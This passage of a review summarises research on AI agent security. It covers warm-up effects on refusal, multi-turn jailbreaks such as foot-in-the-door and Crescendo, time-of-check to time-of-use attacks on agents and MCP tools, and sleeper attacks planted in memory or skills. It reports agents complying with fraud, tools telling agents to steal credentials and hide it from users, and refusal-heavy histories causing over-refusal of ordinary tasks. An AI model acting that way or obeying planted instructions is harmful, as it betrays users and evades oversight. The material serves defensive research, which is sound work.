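| Random requests, real replies | 60% | 26% | 60% | 73% | 85% |
| Empty requests, real replies | 42% | 49% | 57% | 68% | 83% |
| Random requests and replies | 70% | 36% | 38% | 77% | 85% |
| Empty requests and replies | 22% | 57% | 36% | 65% | 83% |

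Sun and colleagues conclude that the requests matter most. When they started from a history of empty turns, adding the real requests raised safety by an average of 17 points across the seven models, while adding the agent's real replies raised it by 8. Llama-3.3-70B fits this pattern well, with safety of at least 62% whenever the real requests were present and at most 57% without them.

Other models fit less well. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B were safer after 20 exchanges of nonsense than after 20 genuine tasks. Nonsense and empty turns each lowered the safety of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B below their cold-start levels. All seven models were safer when random text replaced their own replies than when they had done the work, so experience of doing the tasks can't by itself explain the rise in the safety rate.

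### Hidden states and the "agent persona"

Sun and colleagues also recorded the models' hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent its input, at the first token of the agent's response to each threat. They reduced each state to a point on a plane and drew a straight line to separate the runs that ended safely from those that didn't. The line classified more than 90% of the runs correctly. At depth 0, most of the points were on the unsafe side, but by depth 10, many of the same requests had moved to the safe side.

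So the outcome can largely be predicted before the agent has written anything. It is less clear what the line separates. A refusal usually begins with text and compliance with a tool call, so the two sides could partly reflect whether the agent is about to write text or use a tool. To test whether the states cause safe behaviour, researchers would need to shift them artificially and see whether the agent's action changes.

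Sun and colleagues' explanation is that a run of ordinary tasks puts the model into an "agent persona", a role in which it takes more care. The system prompt and the list of tools already assign the role of agent at depth 0, but apparently that isn't enough. The explanation is a reasonable guess, though they never measured the persona separately from the safety it is meant to explain. It also doesn't easily explain why random text made two of the models safer than real tasks did.

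### Safer, or just using fewer tools?

An agent that has stopped calling tools can't send money to a fraudster, so it would score well on SODA while being useless. To check for this, Sun and colleagues ran two tests of ordinary tool use, API-Bank and the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Scores often collapsed after stock agreeable replies. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model learns from its apparent past replies that it can answer a task with a line of text and no tool call.

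| Model | Safety, stock replies | API-Bank score, stock replies | API-Bank score, real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% → 90% | 78% → 50% | 79% → 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25% → 86% | 86% → 84% | 86% → 89% |
| Qwen3-30B | 60% → 84% | 88% → 65% | 87% → 85% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 83% → 90% | 79% → 74% | 79% → 77% |

For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B, some of the safety gain after stock replies probably came from a loss of tool use. But Llama-3.3-70B gained 61 points of safety and lost only 2 points on API-Bank and 3 on BFCL, so lost tool use can't be the whole explanation, even for stock replies.

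Real warm-up work barely changed how well the models used tools. Across the seven models, scores rose by an average of 0.1 points on BFCL and 0.6 on API-Bank, and no score fell by more than 4 points. This is good evidence that the main result doesn't come from agents giving up on tools. A more direct check would be to present harmless requests at the same depths in SODA and count the refusals. Sun and colleagues did this for a history full of refusals but not for ordinary warm-up.

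One of their alternative defences was to fill the model's history with harmful requests and short refusals. This brought SODA safety to between 90% and 99%, but it also led the two Llama models to refuse 13% to 15% of ordinary tasks, and Qwen3-30B's safety rate on another benchmark, AgentHarm, fell from 63% to 22%.

They also trained Qwen3-4B on a dataset of harmful requests with refusals and harmless tasks with tool calls. Its cold-start safety rose from 44% to 91%, but its BFCL score fell from 64% to 17%. Training also reversed the cold-start gap, with safety dropping to 82% after five ordinary tasks and recovering only to 86% after 20. The gap therefore depends on how a model was trained, and warming up this one would make it less safe.

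### Warm-up as a defence

Sun and colleagues recommend having an agent complete 5 to 10 ordinary tasks at the start of each session and keeping that history when the user arrives. To test whether the effect carries over to two existing benchmarks, they placed matching ordinary tasks before the benchmark tasks. AgentHarm has 176 openly harmful tasks. Agent Safety Bench has 2,000 tasks whose risks are often less explicit, and it uses a different judge. The table shows the average of the published safety rates for all seven models.

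| Benchmark | Depth 0 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 47% | 67% | 70% | 72% |
| AgentHarm | 57% | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| Agent Safety Bench | 43% | 49% | 51% | 51% |

The reported gains of 23 points on AgentHarm and 8 on Agent Safety Bench are for 20 warm-up tasks. The recommended 5 to 10 tasks give gains of about 16 to 19 points on AgentHarm and 6 to 7 on Agent Safety Bench. Warm-up is useful against blatant requests, but agents still failed about half the time on Agent Safety Bench, the subtler benchmark.

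The paper describes the overhead of warm-up tasks as almost nothing, which is true compared with retraining a model. But each task can take several rounds of tool calls, and the agent then carries the extra text through every later step. An operator would also need a sandbox or a saved transcript so that an invoice agent, for example, doesn't pay real bills as practice. The lighter version the paper suggests, which lists ordinary requests and leaves the replies blank, isn't reliable. It lowered Qwen3.5-9B's safety on AgentHarm from 65% to 49%.

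A simpler measure, adding two sentences to the system prompt, did nearly as well in the paper's own tests. The sentences told the agent to put user safety first and to refuse harmful requests politely. For six of the seven models, the cold-start safety rate with this instruction was no more than four points below the rate after 20 warm-up tasks without it. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, reached 61% with the instruction and 62% with the tasks. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which reached only 15% with the instruction alone.

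Sun and colleagues stress that the instruction didn't close the gap between depths 0 and 20, which is true for most models. The two measures also worked well together, taking Llama-3.3-70B to 88%. Still, an operator would probably start with the instruction, after checking how it affects ordinary tool use, for which Sun and colleagues give no figures.

### Frontier closed models

All seven models have open weights, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues left out closed models because of the expense, the lack of access to hidden states, and the possibility that a provider's external filters could block the request before the model responds. They think the gap is general because it appears in four model families. That is a reason to expect it in other models, but the gap reversed in the retrained Qwen3-4B, so it is worth testing each model.

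The closest test on frontier models used chat without tools. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 60 questions they sometimes decline, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. All nine were less willing to answer, by 18 points on average, after first answering a neutral question on the same topic. This apparent warm-up effect didn't appear with requests from public refusal benchmarks, where the same kind of opening question made no difference or slightly raised compliance. Most of the benchmark requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, so they are closer to what an agent would face.

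Jordan also tried opening with a more extreme version of the same question, which the model usually refused. Claude Opus 5 then answered the milder version 66% of the time, up from 29% when asked directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 25% to 2%. The same opening moved these two frontier models in opposite directions, so results for open models may not predict how a particular closed model will behave.

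### A foot in the door

People who grant a small request become more likely to grant a larger one, which social psychologists call the "foot-in-the-door" effect. In *Breaking ReAct Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect in agents built from four models, including GPT-4o-mini. Putting a harmless request, such as a simple sum, before a malicious one raised the average attack success rate from 42% to 76%, and the rate for GPT-4o-mini from 9% to 54%.

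The harmless task raised the danger here, unlike in the cold-start result, but the session had no earlier tasks. The agent read the harmless and harmful requests together, in the same injected text within one tool result. Nakash and colleagues didn't test requests from the user, though they suspect the method would work there too.

Their explanation is that once an agent's thought includes a plan to do something, the agent usually goes ahead without reconsidering. When they wrote both the harmless and the malicious action into the agent's thought, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on average. The harmless request seems to help by getting the attacker's text accepted into the plan. The order of the two requests in the text made a difference of 13 points, while the order in which the agent was to carry them out made a difference of 4. Reading the harmless request first therefore seems to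 matter more than carrying it out first.

Using a second model to check each thought for safety reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 66% to 2% when the harmless request was a calculation. The second model also wrongly flagged 16% of harmless thoughts.

### Gradual escalation

A user can also lead up to a harmful request over several turns. In Crescendo, one of three attack methods in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), the attacker starts with innocent-looking messages and gradually moves towards the real goal. If the model refuses, the attacker deletes that turn and tries another, so the model's context contains no refusals. A Crescendo session may have as many turns as a session of ten ordinary tasks, but the attacker has selected every turn in it.

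Several studies have found that agents are vulnerable to this kind of pressure. In *AgentLAB* (2026), attacks on GPT-4o and Qwen-3 succeeded more often when the attacker could use more turns. *Helpful to a Fault* is a useful comparison because it uses scenarios from AgentHarm, the benchmark on which warm-up helped. Its automated attacker used a harmless-looking persona and worked through an illicit plan one stage at a time, adjusting each message to the agent's last reply. Agents completed substantially more of the illicit tasks this way than when they received the whole request at once.

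The history may not fully explain these results, because an attacker who can rewind, rephrase and start again gets many more chances than a user who asks once. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, each goal got 20 attempts of up to ten turns. *MT-JailBench* (2026) controls for this by fixing the number of turns and retries and varying one part of the attack at a time.

Ordinary tasks can even help an attacker when they come between the pieces of a harmful request. In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) split 365 harmful tasks into series of innocent-looking requests, which raised the attack success rate by 16 percentage points on average and by 27 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a smaller test on Claude, they inserted unrelated simple tasks between the pieces, and success rose further as they added more. These tasks may have made the connection between the pieces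 harder to see, whereas in SODA the ordinary work comes before a complete harmful request.

### Refusals in long contexts

A long session also fills the model's context, which could weaken refusals whatever the text contains. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to AgentHarm tasks. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but the results section describes a fall by half. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high.

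These refusal rates are poor measures of safety on their own. At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks had dropped from 80% to 40%, and Grok's to zero. A model that can't complete any task does little harm by agreeing to a harmful request. Hadeliya and colleagues also found that a small share of refusals came after the agent had begun to act, by which time it might already have gathered information or called outside services.

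In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in chat to separate the effect of text length from the effect of how the harmful aim appears in the text. When the text contained the complete harmful request, the models' average rate of safe responses was 100% with no padding and 95% with 64,000 tokens of padding. When the request was split into two fragments, the rates were 60% and 45%. Splitting the request therefore lowered the rate much more than adding length did. Padding had a larger effect on Gemini 3 Flash, whose rate fell from 100% to 55% even when the request was stated in full.

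### What separates the two kinds of history

The ordinary tasks in SODA are unrelated to the harm that follows. They neither ask the agent to accept a milder version of it nor supply any part of it. The complete request then arrives in a single message that the agent can recognise as harmful. In an escalating conversation, the attacker chooses earlier turns to influence later ones, and the final message may look harmless by itself. Studies of such conversations usually change the request as well as the history, whereas SODA keeps the request the same.

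Results for GPT-5 mini suggest that an earlier turn can make the same model either more or less likely to comply. Jordan cites an experiment by Meincke and colleagues in which a scripted record of earlier compliance raised the share of objectionable requests the model didn't refuse from 33% to 66%. In Jordan's own test, asking one neutral question beforehand lowered its compliance from 46% to 12%. The two experiments used different final requests, so the sizes of these effects aren't comparable.

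An operator therefore can't treat the number of completed tasks as a sign that an agent is safe. Warm-up also leaves an opening for attack, because the user can keep talking after it ends. Sun and colleagues always presented the threat as one direct request straight after the ordinary tasks, so they didn't test whether ten routine tasks still help when the user then spends another ten turns working towards a fraud.

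## Changes made between an agent's check and its action

An attacker may not need to persuade an agent to do harm if they can change the details of an action after the agent has checked them. In the invoice task, the agent drafts a $40,000 transfer at step 10, confirms that the account number matches the vendor database, and submits the draft at step 12. Someone with access to the payment system could change the account number on the draft at step 11. The agent would then send the money to an account it had never seen, even though the user's request was honest and everything the agent read was true when it read it.

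Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) bug. A program checks that something is safe, that thing changes, and the program then acts as if it were still safe. The time between the check and the action is the *check-to-use gap*.

### The swapped file

The classic case comes from Unix, an operating system that lets many people share one machine. Some Unix programs run with an administrator's powers but do work for ordinary users. Suppose such a program saves text to a file that the user names. It should write only to files the user is already allowed to change, so it first calls *access* to check the user's permission, then calls *open* to open the file.

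Both calls refer to the file by name. Between the calls, an attacker can replace the file with a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another file, such as the system's password list. The program checked the harmless file, but it now uses its administrator powers to overwrite the password list.

Researchers have known about such bugs since the 1970s. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, traced them to names that come to refer to a different object between uses. They also described a method for finding possible cases in a program, and the method found a flaw that nobody had noticed.

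The most complete fix is an *atomic* operation, which checks and acts in one indivisible step. A program can also open the file first and keep the *handle* the system returns. The handle still refers to the same file even if the name later points to a different one, so the program can use it both to check permissions and to write. It doesn't prevent changes to the file's contents. If neither fix is available, the program can check again just before it acts, which shortens the gap but doesn't close it.

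### Longer gaps and old copies

In Unix programs, the gap between a check and the action that follows often lasts only milliseconds. An agent's gap is usually longer because it checks and acts in separate tool calls, with the model's reasoning in between. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) reports an average of 1.70 seconds between two such calls in a simulated Slack workspace. For agents that operate a web browser, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a single reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds. If a person has to approve the action, the gap can grow to minutes or hours.

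The usual fixes are also harder to apply to agents. In a conventional program, the programmer sets the order of the calls, so an engineer can find a risky pair and fix it permanently. An agent generates a new sequence of calls for each request. Its check may also consist of reading a message and drawing a conclusion, and no operating system offers a way to combine that with the action that follows into a single atomic operation.

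If a source changes after an agent checks it, the agent can end up acting on an old copy. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes each tool result in the agent's context as a snapshot that may be outdated as soon as someone modifies the source. An account number from step 7 looks the same at step 12 whether or not the database has changed since. The paper proposes software that records which source each passage came from and updates the passage when the source changes. That could work for a company's own files and records, but it would be less useful for an outside website, whose owner has no reason to announce a change. If the agent saves its copy in memory, weeks can pass between the check and the action.

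### The odds of a change in the gap

Suppose that changes to a record arrive at random, once an hour on average. The chance that at least one falls in a gap of length *g* is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*g*/*T*)

where *T* is the average time between changes, here one hour.

| Check-to-use gap | Chance of at least one change |
|---|---|
| 0.07 seconds | 0.002% |
| 1.7 seconds | 0.05% |
| 20 seconds | 0.55% |
| 10 minutes | 15% |
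| 1 hour | 63% |

An agent with a 20-second gap would run into five or six changes in 1,000 payments. Adding a ten-minute wait for approval would raise that to more than 150. Most of these changes would be harmless, such as a corrected phone number.

This calculation describes accidental changes, but an attacker can do far better than chance by timing the change. The owner of a website can see the agent's request arrive, wait two seconds and change the page. If the agent always takes at least five seconds to act, the change falls in the gap every time, however often the page normally changes. The attacker needs to see the check happen, have write access to whatever the agent checked, and know roughly how long the agent takes to act.

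In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how timing affected safeguards on a PostgreSQL database. One safeguard read the record again, checked it, and then wrote to it with a separate command, leaving a gap of well under a millisecond between the check and the write. When up to 16 other programs changed records at random moments, at most 0.2% of attempts ended in an unsafe write. When the experimenters placed a change exactly in that gap, 45.5% did, the same as with no check. The other 54.5% of attempts involved a harmless change or none, so the safeguard prevented no unsafe writes in this test.

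Few real attackers could hit so short a gap on purpose. The 45.5% figure also reflects the mix of cases in the experiment, so it doesn't predict how often real attacks would succeed. But the comparison shows that testing with random changes can make a faulty safeguard look almost perfect.

### TOCTOU-Bench

Lilienthal and Hong built TOCTOU-Bench, the first benchmark for this bug in agents. They started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, an existing test suite with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. They kept 66 after removing the prompt-injection tasks and any task with fewer than two tool calls, since the bug needs both a check and a use.

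They then went through each task's reference solution by hand. A task counted as vulnerable if an earlier tool call read the state of something, such as an inbox or calendar, and a later call relied on that state staying the same. By this standard, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable. No attacker changed anything in these tests, so the figure counts opportunities for an attack, not successful attacks. It also doesn't measure how much harm a change would do.

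They tested three countermeasures on an agent that ran on GPT-4o.

| Countermeasure | What they measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | Plans with a vulnerability | 55 of 66 | 53 of 66 |
| State integrity monitoring | Vulnerable sequences flagged, reference solutions | – | 25% |
| State integrity monitoring | Vulnerable sequences flagged, the agent's own plans | – | 14% |
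| Tool fusing | Average gap, Slack tasks | 1.70 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| All three | Executed runs with a vulnerability | 12% | 8% |
| All three | Average gap | 1.77 seconds | 0.08 seconds |

In prompt rewriting, a language model rephrases the user's request before the agent makes its plan. A request to check whether a file exists and then open it becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at the time of access. This fixed only two of the vulnerable plans, though it didn't make any safe plan vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong think the original requests were so explicit that they left the agent little choice of tools. The tools are probably part of the problem too, because if one tool reads and another writes, the agent has to call one after the other however the request is worded.

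In state integrity monitoring, GPT-4o reads the descriptions of every ordered pair of tools and labels the pairs in which the first call could be a check that the second relies on. A simple automaton then tracks which calls the agent has made and halts the agent before it completes a labelled pair.

The monitor's area under the ROC curve, which measures how well it told vulnerable sequences from safe ones, was 0.62 on the reference solutions and 0.57 on the agent's own plans. Guessing would give 0.5. For a yes-or-no detector, this score is the average of the share of vulnerable cases it flags and the share of safe cases it doesn't flag. The published figures therefore imply almost no false alarms, although only about ten tasks were safe. But the monitor missed at least three quarters of the vulnerable sequences.

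Tool fusing replaces a flagged pair of tools with one that makes both calls in a row, without running the model in between.

### Why so much remained

The combined fall from 12% to 8% is also small in absolute terms. If the percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the number of vulnerable runs fell from eight to five.

It is also unclear what the 12% counts, since the hand labels marked 55 of the 66 plans, or 83%, as vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong don't reconcile the two figures. The 12% may include only the runs that the monitor flagged. The monitor caught 14% of the vulnerable plans, or about eight, and eight of 66 is 12%. If so, most of the vulnerable runs are counted in neither the 12% nor the 8%, and the remaining share is much larger than 8%.

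The software fuses only the pairs that the monitor has flagged, so the monitor limits what fusing can do. The monitor did badly because it was given only descriptions of the tools. The human labellers also had the user's request and the agent's plan, which show whether a later action depends on an earlier reading. The obvious next experiment is to give the monitor that information too.

Another weakness of fusing is that the fused tool may not recheck the information the agent relied on, as one of the published examples shows. The user asks the agent to find the Slack channel where Alice asked about her coffee mug and to reply that the mug is in the meeting room. The agent lists the channels, reads the messages in four of them and writes its reply. The monitor flags the pair "list channels, send message", and the software swaps in a fused tool that lists the channels again and immediately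 sends the reply. But the agent was relying on Alice's message, which the fused tool doesn't read again. The 95% reduction applies only to the gap between listing the channels and sending the reply, and the gap between reading Alice's message and answering it is about as long as before.

A second check helps only if the software compares its result with the first and stops when something important differs. The logs contain no such comparison. Fusing the check and the action into one step would work better for conditions that ordinary code can test, such as whether an account number still matches a record, than for conclusions that a model has drawn from a conversation.

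### Web pages that change before the click

Lilienthal and Hong looked at gaps between two tool calls. In a browser, the gap can open within a single step, because the agent looks at the page, thinks about where to click, and clicks on a page that may have changed. Jiang and colleagues define the vulnerability with two conditions:

*s*_c ≠ *s*_u and Bind(*a*, *s*_c) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*_u)

Here *s*_c is the state of the page at the check, *s*_u is its state at the use, and Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. Bishop and Dilger described something similar in 1996, with a file name instead of a screen position.

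The team tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases. Nine of the cases were pages the team had built, which changed on a fixed schedule, and five were live websites, including eBay and Yahoo Finance.

| What changes | Example | Cases | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the button that opens an article | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 7 | 10 of 10 |
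| Validity | A one-time login code expires before the agent submits it | 2 | 10 of 10 |

Within each row, an agent either passed every case or failed every case. Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use withstood layout changes because they select an element in the page's code. Their click still reaches the right button after it moves, and fails if the button has gone. The other seven agents click on screen coordinates. Midscene, one of the seven, also reads the page's structure, but this didn't help because it still clicks by position. Selecting an element is like the Unix fix of using a handle in place of a name, and it has the same limit. The agent can still click the right button after the price next to it has changed.

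These results show that the agents don't look again before they act. We can't tell from them how often this would cause errors in ordinary use, because the pages built for the tests were designed to change while the agent was thinking. Some of the failures are also mild. On Yahoo Finance, an agent failed if the share price moved before the agent could report it, which would happen to a person too. An expired code blocks the agent but doesn't redirect its action. The ticket and pop-up cases are more worrying because the agent completes a purchase or a click that the user didn't want.

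### A check just before the click

Jiang and colleagues first tried a system prompt that warned the agent to be careful about page updates. The warning made no measurable difference, which isn't surprising because the agent is still working from the old screenshot.

The paper's main defence uses features that browsers already have. While the model generates its next action, the browser records changes to the page's structure, its text and the size of its elements. Just before the click, the software checks the record. If it contains any change, the software cancels the click and alerts the user.

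They tested the defence on one of the ten agents, a sample application from OpenAI, with ten runs of each case. Every case produced at least one failure without the defence, and none did with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the click.

An attacker who sees the page load could still try to time a change to fall within the remaining gap. If the agent's thinking time is equally likely to be anything from *a* to *b* seconds, and the gap lasts *w* seconds, a single change succeeds with a probability of at most *w*/(*b* − *a*). The team estimated the thinking time at 10 to 15 seconds, so a gap of 0.13 seconds gives 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In 1,000 trials with a change at exactly 13 seconds, the attack succeeded twice. In another 1,000 with a change at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds, it succeeded three times. Both results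 are about a tenth of the predicted rate, perhaps because real thinking times vary more widely. Without the defence, the attacker could have made the change at any point in the first ten seconds.

The defence also stops the agent when a change is harmless. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other widgets, which update all the time, would cause unnecessary alerts. They measured how many attacks the defence blocked, but not how many ordinary tasks the agent could still finish. An attacker could keep altering the page to prevent the agent from completing its task, which Jiang and colleagues list as one of the attacker's goals. The defence cannot detect a price that has changed on the seller's server but not yet on the page.

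They suggest that browsers should let an agent submit a click with a condition, such as the identity of the button, and refuse the click if the condition no longer holds. This would make the check and the click a single atomic operation, but no browser offers it yet as a general feature.

### Deciding which changes matter

Databases do offer conditional writes, so an agent that updates records can have a stricter safeguard, but choosing the condition is difficult. In one operation that Zheng and colleagues tested, an agent is about to promote a data snapshot because the snapshot has passed validation. Before the agent acts, someone may update an audit field, which has no bearing on the promotion, or the snapshot may fail a new validation, which removes the reason to promote it. Either change gives the record a new version number.

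The table gives results for 3,200 scripted attempts per safeguard, half with a dangerous change and half with a harmless one.

| Safeguard | Dangerous changes that got through | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|---|
| Separate check before the write | 100% | 0% |
| Write only if nothing in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Write only if this record's version is the same | 0% | 80% |
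| Write only if the stated safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |

Checking the conditions themselves covers only those that someone thought to write down. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside the stated conditions, such as an approval that had expired since the agent read it. The condition check missed all five, while the version check stopped three. For a large payment, where an unnecessary delay does little harm, it may be worth using both checks.

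The version check can also fail in a way specific to language models. An agent that has to supply the version number it saw may get it wrong, as Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, did in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version, so the database accepted an unsafe write. This never happened when the software around the agent recorded the number itself.

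The message an agent receives after a block affects what it does next. Four small open models tried the unsafe action again 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a copy that might be out of date. The rate was 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and the current value. The database would still have blocked these attempts, but having fewer of them reduces reliance on the safeguard being complete.

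In the invoice task, the payment system could refuse the transfer unless the account on the draft still matches the vendor database. This is straightforward if the payment and vendor records are in one database. If they are in separate systems, the vendor record can still change after the check and before the transfer. Zheng and colleagues found unsafe writes in 9.1% of attempts when an outside service checked the authorisation and someone revoked it before the write.

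### Tools that change after approval

Approving a tool is also a check, and months can pass between the approval and a later use of the tool. In the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) traces the problems of stale data and altered tools to the same root cause, which is that software checks an authorisation once and then treats it as valid indefinitely. Rashidi found that researchers study the two problems separately and don't cite each other's work, although checking again before use could help with both.

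Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside programs. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that the code editor Cursor asked users to approve an MCP tool once and then tied the approval to the tool's name. Anyone who could edit a shared project could add a harmless tool, wait for a colleague to approve it, and replace the command behind the name. Cursor would then run the new command without asking each time the colleague opened the project. After the researchers reported the flaw in July 2025, Cursor updated the editor to require a new approval after any change, even an added space. The security company Tenable reported that nobody had exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

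The open-source agent OpenClaw had several bugs of this kind in early 2026, and they closely follow the Unix pattern. In GitLab's *GHSA-q399-23r3-hfx4* (2026), the approval covered a program's name but not the program it referred to. In GitLab's *GHSA-mwcg-wfq3-4gjc* (2026), a symbolic link to the working directory could change between approval and execution. In GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), someone could get approval to run a script and then rewrite the script without changing the approved command.

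OpenClaw's developers fixed the script problem by tying the approval to a snapshot of the file. A handle wouldn't have worked, because the file was the same and only its contents had changed. Their first fix, on March 7, covered shell scripts and a few other types. A review the next day found two types it had missed, and the complete fix followed on March 9. The attacker could be the person or program that requested the approval, and so wouldn't have to guess when to change the file.

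Unlike these flaws, which researchers or developers found, the email tool postmark-mcp was a real attack. According to the security company Koi, the tool worked properly for fifteen versions, then version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly copied every outgoing email to the developer. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using it, assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads were active. The Hacker News (2025) put total downloads at 1,643, so the tool can't have had many weeks at that rate. The developer had uploaded the package only that month, on September 15, so it hadn't taken long to build up a record of harmless versions.

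A tool can also change its description without a new version. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an MCP server that offered to format and summarise text. After three ordinary tool calls, it began sending the agent new tool descriptions, with instructions to look for passwords and access keys and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who tried the tool once or twice would have seen nothing wrong. On August 10, 2026, one GitHub account made 23 requests within 74 minutes to add the server or related files to other people's projects. None of the projects had merged the change when Fogel reviewed them, so the campaign may have had no victims. The research company Invariant Labs had demonstrated a similar delayed change in April 2025, using it to make an agent forward a user's WhatsApp history.

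Fogel recommends that agent software store a fingerprint of each tool's description when the user approves the tool, and ask for approval again if the description changes. This would catch Deadbugz. It wouldn't catch postmark-mcp if the description stayed the same, because the change was in the code. To guard against a code change, the user would have to approve a particular version of the code and stop it from updating automatically.

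### Attacks with no text to filter

A prompt injection works by getting the model to follow an instruction. A time-of-check to time-of-use attack can instead change the thing the model is acting on, without giving the model any instructions. Jiang and colleagues excluded prompt injection from their study because of this difference, and their agents still failed. The ticket page showed one price and later a different one, and both were true when shown. Filtering instructions out of tool results or training the model to ignore them would not help here, because the page contained no injected instructions.

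The same is true of postmark-mcp. The agent called the tool to send an email, and the tool reported success. The line that copied the email ran in code the model never read. Deadbugz combines the two kinds of attack, because the change after approval delivers an instruction that the agent then reads. A text filter could catch that instruction, but only if the filter covers tool descriptions as well as tool results and rescans them whenever they change.

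Two of the four factors of expected damage need adjusting for these attacks. An attack can succeed without the agent reading any of the attacker's content, so exposure is replaced by the chance that the change falls between the agent's check and its action. The chance that the agent "follows" becomes the chance that it acts without noticing the change, which is close to 1 for an agent that never checks again. A conditional attack success rate that counts only runs in which the agent read hostile text would leave these attacks out.

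## Planted content that waits in context, memory or skills

Checking a payment against a saved record won't help if an attacker has already corrupted the record. The invoice agent could save false bank details to its memory in one episode and use them in a later one, when a user makes a legitimate request to pay the supplier with the details on file.

In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li and colleagues call this a "sleeper attack" and define it by two conditions. Let *h*ₜ be the record of episode *t*, and let *U*(*h*) be 1 if the attacker achieves the goal during that episode and 0 otherwise. For some later episode *t* + *k*,

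*U*(*h*ₜ) = 0 and *U*(*h*ₜ₊ₖ) = 1

Between the two episodes, the hostile content is ordinary text in the agent's persistent state, so someone could in principle find and delete it, unlike a trigger trained into a model's weights.

### Three places to wait

Planted content in a session history stays in the conversation as part of the tool result that carried it. The model reads it again at every step of every later episode until the session ends.

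Memory adds two steps. The agent, or a separate program that monitors the conversation, has to write a note. Later, something has to select that note and put it in the context. Once the agent has read the attacker's content, the chance that the attack succeeds is

**P(written) × P(retrieved, given written) × P(acted on, given retrieved)**

The first two factors together determine exposure in the later episode.

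A *skill* is a saved set of instructions for one kind of task, such as paying an invoice, and some agents revise their skills as they work. Skills, like memory, persist after the session ends, so the agent reads a hostile line in a skill each time it uses that skill, as part of a procedure it is supposed to follow.

### Three things to plant

Li and colleagues compare three strategies. The simplest is a dormant instruction, which the agent should carry out when a later request arrives.

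The second is an instruction that makes the agent ask the user for something the attacker doesn't know. In one simulated run, the agent had saved such an instruction in a skill for looking up locations. When the user later asked for nearby coffee shops, the agent first asked for the ID of a private code repository and the name of a collaborator. It gave the collaborator access to the repository, then listed the coffee shops.

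The third is a corrupted fact, which leads the agent to take the action the user requested but with a wrong value. In another run, a user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop, and the agent deleted the product whose ID the attacker had supplied. When the attack took place within a single episode, the same model asked for confirmation before deleting anything.

### Attacks now and attacks later

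The benchmark has 474 base cases in four versions each, or 1,896 in total. In the direct version, the attack has to work in the same episode that the agent reads it. In the other three, the agent reads the content in one episode and receives a harmless request in the next. Between the two episodes, the content stays in session history, memory or a skill. The harms include unauthorised payments, stolen accounts, unsafe commands to household devices and leaks of private data. A language model simulated the results of 330 tools.

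The table gives the mean attack success rates for seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

| What the attacker plants | Direct | Session history | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Instruction to ask the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| Corrupted fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Both kinds of instruction worked best in skills, while corrupted facts worked best in session history. One reason is that a fact in session history is already in place, but the agent has to save it to a skill, which it did in only 66% of runs. When the agent saved the fact, the attack succeeded 90% of the time.

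Models varied widely around these averages. GPT-5.4 never followed either kind of instruction from session history, but it followed dormant instructions from memory and from skills in about 35% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 6% of dormant instructions directly and 93% through skills. A model's resistance to ordinary injections is therefore a poor predictor of how it will respond to instructions with the same aim in saved state.

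A model can also have a low attack success rate because it is less capable. Among four sizes of the open model Qwen3, the largest was the most vulnerable to all three strategies on average. Corrupted facts in skills succeeded in 1% of runs with the smallest version and 54% with the largest, probably because the smallest often failed to use its skills. But a model can resist attacks without being less useful. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash each completed about 65% of the users' own tasks under attack, but attacks succeeded in 56% of runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 11% with Qwen3.5-Flash.

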